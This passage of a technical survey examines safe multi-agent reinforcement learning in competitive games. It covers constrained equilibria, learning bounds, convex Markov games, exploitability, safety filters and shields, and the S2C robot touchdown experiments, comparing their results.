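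A shared coin closes this gap, as it closed the duality gap under a limit on losses. If the teammates use one coin toss to decide whether both choose heads or both choose tails, the team guarantees itself 1/2.

When a team faces an opponent, it must also keep the result of the toss secret. An opponent that knows the result can choose the other side every time, and the team wins nothing. A feature of the starting position that both armies can see, such as which side the opponent appears on, would therefore be a poor source of randomness against an opponent that learns.

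### Equilibria under limits

In a constrained Nash equilibrium, no player can improve its payoff by changing only its own policy while staying within the limits. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from earlier work by Altman and Shwartz. When both sides had the same cap in the attacking game, every pair of probabilities with pq = 0.5 was an equilibrium of this kind. The payoffs were zero-sum, but the team's payoff ranged from −0.5 to +0.5 across these equilibria, so limits, like penalties, can remove the guarantee of a single value.

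Such an equilibrium may not exist. A standard existence theorem for games with finitely many states and actions assumes that every player can meet its own limits with room to spare, whatever the others do. A strong enemy can make that impossible. For example, with a cap of 0.3, even Hold back would fail against the hunter, which kills 0.4 of the team's members per game.

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) reviews results that hold under other conditions. Dufour and colleagues proved some of these for absorbing games, which are certain to end, as most battles are. They proved others under a condition called ARAT, which requires that each player affect rewards and changes of state separately, with the effects added together. Combat rarely meets this condition, because whether a shot hits depends on what the target does at the same moment.

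Even when an equilibrium exists, its policies may be complicated. Players in these games generally need to base their actions on the whole history, whereas a single agent can often use only the current state (Altman et al., 2008). Researchers have therefore looked for special cases with simpler solutions. In *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*, Altman, Sarkar and Solan reduce one such case to a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Only one player's actions affect how the state changes in that case, unlike in a battle, where both armies' actions do.

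### What the bounds of Ding and colleagues cover

Ding and colleagues prove how fast two players can learn a constrained equilibrium. The players have opposite rewards, and their combined expected cost must stay within a shared budget b. Neither knows in advance how its actions change its state. The proof assumes that some pair of policies keeps the combined cost strictly below b.

Regret here is the total shortfall of both players, over T games, compared with the equilibrium. Violation is the total amount by which the combined cost exceeds the budget. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, neither is larger than

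(|X| + |Y|) L √( T (|A| + |B|) )

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states for the two players, |A| and |B| the numbers of actions, and L the number of steps in a game. Both bounds grow with the square root of T, so the average per game shrinks as the players practise. Playing 100 times as many games makes the bound on the average ten times smaller.

Games below the budget offset games above it, so with a budget of 4, costs of 7 in one game and 1 in the next count as no violation.

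Ding and colleagues assume independent transitions, which is the more serious problem for combat. Each player's next state and cost depend only on its own state and action. A battle violates this assumption because a soldier's health depends on whether the enemy shoots. The assumption could fit two delivery companies that compete for customers with separate fleets and share a noise limit. Under it, the hunter could never raise Measured's losses from 1.5 to 2.6, so the theorem leaves out the main difficulty that an opponent creates.

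That difficulty will be hard to add. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier result that when costs change arbitrarily from game to game, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than the number of games, even if the opponent's policy is fixed. They avoid this problem by assuming that costs vary only randomly around a fixed average. An enemy that keeps learning new ways to kill the same team looks more like the case where costs change arbitrarily.

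The shared budget also raises the question of who should be penalized for a violation. If the budget is 4 and Red's policy uses 3.5, Blue has only 0.5 left, even if it has done nothing wrong. Ding and colleagues penalize both players at the same rate for any excess, whoever caused it. They mention separate limits as an extension, which would suit opposing armies better.

Feng, Dorothy and Fu study a shared limit on a cost that depends on everyone's actions together, which is closer to how losses occur in battle. But their learning algorithm is for potential games, in which a single function captures every player's incentive to change its policy. This description fits teammates with a common reward but not two armies trying to beat each other.

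### Convex Markov games

Some safety goals fit neither a fixed penalty per dangerous step nor a hard limit. A designer might accept agents spending up to 5% of their time in danger and add a penalty of 0.1 for each percentage point above that. The penalty would then be zero at 4% and 0.3 at 8%. With a fixed penalty per dangerous step, the total at 8% would be twice the total at 4%.

*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) defines a class of games that allows such goals. A player's payoff can be any continuous, concave function of its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Concave means that the payoff for the average of two occupancy measures is never less than the average of their payoffs. An ordinary Markov game is the special case in which the payoff is a weighted sum of these shares.

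This flexibility makes learning harder. In the example, one more dangerous step adds no penalty if the agent has spent little time in danger, but adds 0.1 per percentage point if it has spent a lot. The agent's expected future results therefore depend on its past as well as its current state, so methods that learn a value for each state no longer apply directly.

Gemp and colleagues prove that these games always have an equilibrium in which every player uses a single policy, which may choose actions at random. No efficient algorithm is known for finding such an equilibrium, even in ordinary Markov games in general, and there is strong theoretical evidence that none exists. The researchers' method reduces an upper bound on how much any player could gain by changing its policy. It isn't guaranteed to succeed, but they report that it worked well in practice, including in a simulated warehouse,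 where it found policies that favoured safe long-term behaviour.

If two players with exactly opposite payoffs simply keep improving their policies against each other, they may cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that guarantees they settle close to an equilibrium. The method subtracts a small term from the payoff so that one player has exactly one best response to each opposing policy, and that response changes only gradually as the opponent's policy changes. The number of steps grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and with the accuracy required.

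The result doesn't cover teams that are each penalized for their own losses, because their payoffs aren't opposite. It also doesn't cover a team whose members choose independently, because such a team can't act as one player. Ten marines with 45 health points each on a 32-by-32 grid have more than 10⁴⁶ possible combinations of positions and health, so even polynomial growth in the number of states is far from practical without some way of grouping similar states.

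### When "safe" means hard to exploit

Researchers who study competitive games often call a policy "safe" if it guarantees a certain payoff, a meaning unrelated to physical harm. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time is safe in this sense because it breaks even on average against anyone. If an opponent chooses rock half the time and the other options a quarter each, always choosing paper wins an average of 0.25 points per round, but it would lose every round to an opponent that always chooses scissors.

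Shen and How try to balance exploiting an opponent with staying hard to exploit. Their agent records ten games against a new opponent and trains a model to imitate it. The model must also stay close to a group of five opponents from earlier training while it keeps learning to beat the agent. The agent then practises against this model.

In the tests, two agents controlled different joints of one simulated robot, with one trying to move it forward and the other backward. The researchers measured adaptation by how well the forward-moving agent did against the new opponent, and robustness by how well it did against a second opponent that kept learning to exploit it. They scaled the scores using two reference methods, shown in the first two rows:

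| Training | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly against the new opponent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Against the earlier group only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Full method | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Model need not resemble the earlier group | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Model doesn't learn to beat the agent | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

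The full method kept at least half of the possible gain from adapting and most of the robustness. When the model didn't have to resemble the earlier group, the agent adapted a little better but became very easy to exploit. These scores may be somewhat optimistic, because Shen and How chose the method's settings using results against the same two opponents. The experiment also had only one agent on each side and didn't measure harm.

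A team can be hard to exploit without keeping its members safe, or the reverse. A team that wins 70% of its games against every possible opponent is very hard to exploit, even if it loses four members in every game. A team that plays hold back rarely loses anyone, but it also rarely wins.

Guaranteeing a total score that includes a penalty for lost members only partly protects them, because a team can offset losses by winning more often. With a loss weight of 0.1, a team can score 0.5 by winning 70% of its games and losing two members in each, or by winning every game and losing all five members each time. A designer who wants to protect the members needs a separate guarantee on losses that holds against a range of opponents.

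### Safety-trained teams under attack

An adversary may also interfere with a team directly instead of playing against it. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested cooperative teams trained with four safety methods, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, on simulated robot and driving tasks. When an attacker tampered with what some of the agents observed, safety costs could rise substantially while the team's reward held steady or increased, so monitoring only the reward would not have revealed the problem.

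Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring safety costs as well, for example by comparing the system's predicted costs with the actual ones. They also suggest training teams to cope with disturbed observations, though they didn't test either defence.

They argue that safety training may itself create a weakness, because agents that rely on each other to stay within shared limits become more predictable. This is plausible, but they attacked only teams with safety training, so they cannot compare them with teams that had none. Their attacker also had full access to the trained networks, which an ordinary opponent would not have, and none of the teams was playing against another team during the attacks.

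## Separating safety from the contest with a filter

With penalties and limits, a single policy must learn both to win and to avoid harm. A designer can instead train the policy only to win and add a safety filter, a component that leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones before the agent carries them out.

### How a filter decides what to block

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, divides a filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed action, and an intervention, which replaces the unsafe ones. The monitor has to look ahead because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out, an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable.

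*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought such filters into reinforcement learning and called them shields. One of its examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and once opened, it must stay open for at least three seconds. The tank could therefore gain 6 litres before the valve can close, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93.

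The designer finds such thresholds by treating safety as a game against the environment, using a simplified model of everything that could happen next. A program removes every unsafe state, then every state from which the environment could force a move into a removed one, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

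For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function, which limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. Suppose the margin is the distance to a wall and may shrink by at most 20% per step. A robot 2 metres away may move 0.4 metres closer, but one 0.5 metres away may move only 0.1 metres. If the policy outputs a longer step, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. Hazra and colleagues used a similar condition as a training loss, which discourages violations but can't block them.

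When a filter replaces an action, the learning algorithm still needs a reward for the action the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the blocked action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent never has to learn which actions are unsafe. With either option, the filter has to stay in place after training.

### Why a team's filter gets expensive

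An agent's action may be safe or unsafe depending on what its teammates do at the same moment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) presents a central shield that checks all the agents' actions together. When the joint action is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible. If one robot stands still in a corridor and a neighbour tries to move into its cell, the shield makes the neighbour stay put, and the neighbour loses 1 point.

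The computation needed for this shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five possible moves, two agents have 25 joint actions, five have 3,125, and ten have almost 10 million. The number of joint positions also grows exponentially. The researchers couldn't compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

Their alternative, factored shielding, gives each small block of the map its own shield, which checks only the agents inside that block. An agent can cross into another block only if both shields allow it. In two navigation tasks, teams of four agents with these shields had no collisions in 20,000 training games. Without shields, teams had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. In the second task, however, the unshielded agents earned more reward.

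Raising the collision penalty was a poor substitute for the filter. In tests with two agents and a simple learning algorithm, higher penalties made the agents slower but did not rule out collisions. On two of the four maps, the agents stopped heading for their targets.

A central shield also can't be used when each agent must act on its own observations. Amato describes work that splits it into one shield per agent. If the agents observe different things and can't communicate, no algorithm can determine in every case whether suitable shields exist.

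Splitting a shield into one per agent can also rule out useful teamwork. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team does best with (1, 0). Each agent's shield must prevent the unsafe pair whatever the teammate does, so both shields block 1 and leave only (0, 0).

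Their remedy is a contract, a set of promises that a program checks together before training. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first agent's shield can allow 1. In one of their tasks, two agents hold doors open while a third runs through. A cautious shield keeps the runner away from the doors unless the other two promise to keep holding them open.

Similarly, the scout described earlier can cross more safely if the guard promises to cover it. But even a covered scout died in 10% of games, because no promise bound the enemy. Adalat and colleagues studied only cooperative tasks, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also ran their tests without an opposing team.

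### Filtering without a loss of performance

Blocking actions might seem bound to make an agent worse at its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it doesn't have to, at least for a single agent. Suppose the filter blocks an action only when it could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. An agent that trains with this filter can reach the same return as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. (A policy that does break the rule may still earn more.)

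The proof requires an exact filter and a safe starting state. Computing an exact filter is practical only up to about six continuous dimensions, such as positions and speeds, so Oh and colleagues learned approximate filters for a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities. One filter relied on a learned estimate of which states were safe and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter.

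Another filter simulated each proposed action followed by emergency manoeuvres, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the car's final return was at least as high as with the unfiltered methods. This guarantee works because a stationary car is safe. A team in combat may have no such safe state to fall back on, since soldiers who stand still are usually in danger.

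### The safety-critical Markov game

An opponent complicates the proof, because the agent's safety and return now both depend on what the opponent does. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to contests with a method called Safety to Competence (S2C). In its main example, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3.0 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's touchdown line first. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately.

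They define a safety-critical Markov game between two players, each of which may be a robot or a group of robots. Player i has a safety margin

mᵢ(s) = min( gᵢ(sᵢ), hᵢ(s₁, s₂) )

where gᵢ depends only on the player's own state and hᵢ depends on both players. In the touchdown game, gᵢ measures the distance to the ground and to the edge of the field, and hᵢ measures the distance between the robots. The game ends as soon as either margin falls below zero, and a player that is alone in violating its margin loses.

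In a collision, both margins can fall below zero, so the game needs a fault rule to pick one loser. Wu and colleagues blame the robot that was moving faster towards the other. If an attacker approaches at 2 metres per second and a defender moves into its path at 0.5, the attacker loses. The rule is easy to apply, but it could reward defenders for getting in the way. Penalties based on fault had also made GT Sophy too aggressive.

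Because the rule always names exactly one loser, the game stays zero-sum. It therefore has a value, under standard assumptions, and a policy's exploitability is

value of the game − the policy's expected payoff against its worst opponent

The value of the symmetric touchdown game is zero, so a policy with an exploitability of 0.2 averages −0.2 against its worst-case opponent.

A fall counts as a defeat, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many wins a fall is worth. The designer still has to choose ρ, the payoff for winning or losing through a violation, because the formal definition leaves it open. As the definition is written, the loser receives −ρ at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, setting ρ to 0.01 makes the total −1, the same as for conceding a touchdown.

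### The perfect filter and the theorem

The theorem begins with the largest set of states from which a player can stay safe forever, whatever its opponent does. A robot running toward the boundary from 30 centimetres away is outside this set if it needs half a metre to stop, even though it is still on the field. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the player inside the set, whatever action the opponent takes. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

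Suppose both players train with perfect filters and reach a Nash equilibrium. By Theorem 1, the filtered policies are also an equilibrium of the original game if both players are restricted to safe policies and the game starts in a state that is safe for both.

To prove this, suppose one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the player would gain just as much by switching in the filtered game. But the players are at an equilibrium of the filtered game, so no player can gain by switching.

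The restriction to safe policies matters even though a violation loses the game. Suppose an attacker is about to score, and the defender can stop it only by diving, which works 30% of the time and otherwise ends in a fall. A defender whose only goal is to win should dive, because it will lose anyway if it doesn't. The filter forbids the dive because of the risk of falling. An opponent without a filter could still dive, and the theorem doesn't limit how much such an opponent can gain.

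### Two stages of training

S2C first trains the filter, ignoring touchdowns. In a simulator, the robot learns to stay safe while an adversary learns to make it fail. This produces a fallback policy for emergencies and a safety critic, a network that estimates how safe an action is. Both receive 62 numbers describing the two robots, and each action is a set of 12 commands to the robot's leg joints.

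In the second stage, both robots learn to play with the filter switched on. The filter checks each action a robot's policy proposes against the worst response it predicts from the opponent. If the critic rejects the action, the filter searches for the closest one that the critic accepts. If there is none, it uses the fallback policy. The robot receives no reward penalty when the filter changes its action, but it experiences the consequences of the new action.

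The reward is 1 for a touchdown and −1 for conceding one, plus a term that helps the robot learn to walk and fades out during training. In about a third of the simulations, the opponent is an earlier saved policy, preferably one that wins about half the time. The filter used in training stays on when the trained robot plays.

### Results on the touchdown field

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that teach safety and winning together. Early termination ends a training game at the first violation. The reward penalty subtracts points for each violation. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that MACPO adapts to teams, and a Lagrangian method both limit average violations. The researchers also tested each of the four with S2C's filter added after training. All nine versions then played each other in the symmetric game, with five training runs per method:

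| Method | Games won | Games without a violation | Won, filter added | Without a violation, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C (filter in training and play) | 76.5% | 90.0% | | |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made all four methods safer, but none of their win rates changed by more than 7.4 percentage points. The filtered versions used the same filter as S2C during play, so greater safety alone can't explain S2C's lead. The filtered Lagrangian robot was the safest but won only 44.6% of its games. It committed a violation in only 8.5% of games, so violations can't account for most of the games it didn't win.

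According to the researchers, these policies never learned to work with the filter. They kept proposing unsafe actions, and the frequent corrections disrupted their play. This fits the results from a second version of the game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends. Adding the filter there cut early termination's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and left its safety rate almost unchanged, at about 69%. S2C won 77.5% of games in this version and avoided violations in 87.9%.

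In the symmetric game, S2C had an exploitability of 0.11, meaning that S2C lost 11 percentage points more games than it won against its strongest opponent. The other methods scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The opponents included robots without filters, so S2C did well against some reckless play that the theorem doesn't cover. But the researchers looked for the strongest opponent only among the policies in the tournament. An opponent trained specifically to beat S2C might do much better, so 0.11 is best read as a minimum.

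S2C also committed violations in 10% of these games. A perfect filter would have prevented them, but the learned filter is an approximation, and Wu and colleagues have no guarantee about how exploitable a policy becomes when its filter makes mistakes.

They then tested real robots against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. A defence succeeded if it kept the human from the line until time ran out.

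| Method | Touchdowns in attack | Safe in attack | Successful defences | Safe in defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 70% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Early termination | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Reward penalty | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| CPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lagrangian | 20% | 20% | 10% | 60% |

In defence, the CPO robot was perfectly safe but never stopped the attacker. It crossed the field without challenging the human, much like the invented Hold back policy. In attack, the CPO robot committed a violation in every trial.

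Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, so the small lead over early termination could be luck. The leads over CPO and the Lagrangian method are much clearer. The hardware tests also did not include the versions with an added filter, so only the simulations separate the effect of having a filter from the effect of training with one.

### From one robot to a team

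These experiments have a learning opponent and a separate measure of safety, but each side has only one robot. The definition allows groups, but a single game value may not exist if the members of a group choose independently, as the game with three pennies showed. A single filter for five of these robots would also have to handle 60 joint commands, while a separate filter for each robot would need something like contracts to avoid blocking safe teamwork.

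The rule that a violation loses the game would also change what a team can achieve. If the five-agent team lost as soon as one member died, the steady version of Measured would never win, because it loses one or two teammates in every game. The all-or-nothing version would still win 70% of its games, because it loses no one in those games. A designer who would accept one death for a victory can't use this rule and has to go back to choosing a penalty for deaths or a limit on them.

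The designer could instead define failure as the third death. The filter would then have to act well before that, while the team could still withdraw. If two agents are dead and the enemy can certainly kill a third, the filter has no safe action left to allow. A filter that forbids any death must prevent certain kills from the start of the game. If agents are safe only out of range, it keeps them there, and the team hardly ever wins.

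Even in the touchdown game, the opponent may be able to force a loss. The collision margin depends on the distance between the robots, and a safe state must stay safe whatever the opponent does. On such a small field, a robot could probably catch and ram an equally fast opponent. There might then be no safe states, so the theorem would not apply to any starting position. Counting a collision only against the robot at fault could avoid this, because the rammed robot would not have violated its margin.

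Like zero-violation limits, filters are better suited to harms that a team can prevent by itself. For example, a filter could block a shot whenever a teammate or a bystander is in the line of fire, but it would still need everyone's position. *Physical AI* lists up-to-date estimates of the surroundings among a filter's basic requirements, along with a fallback for when the filter finds no suitable correction. In the hardware tests, both the robot and the human carried trackers that reported their positions, but a real opponent is unlikely to carry one.
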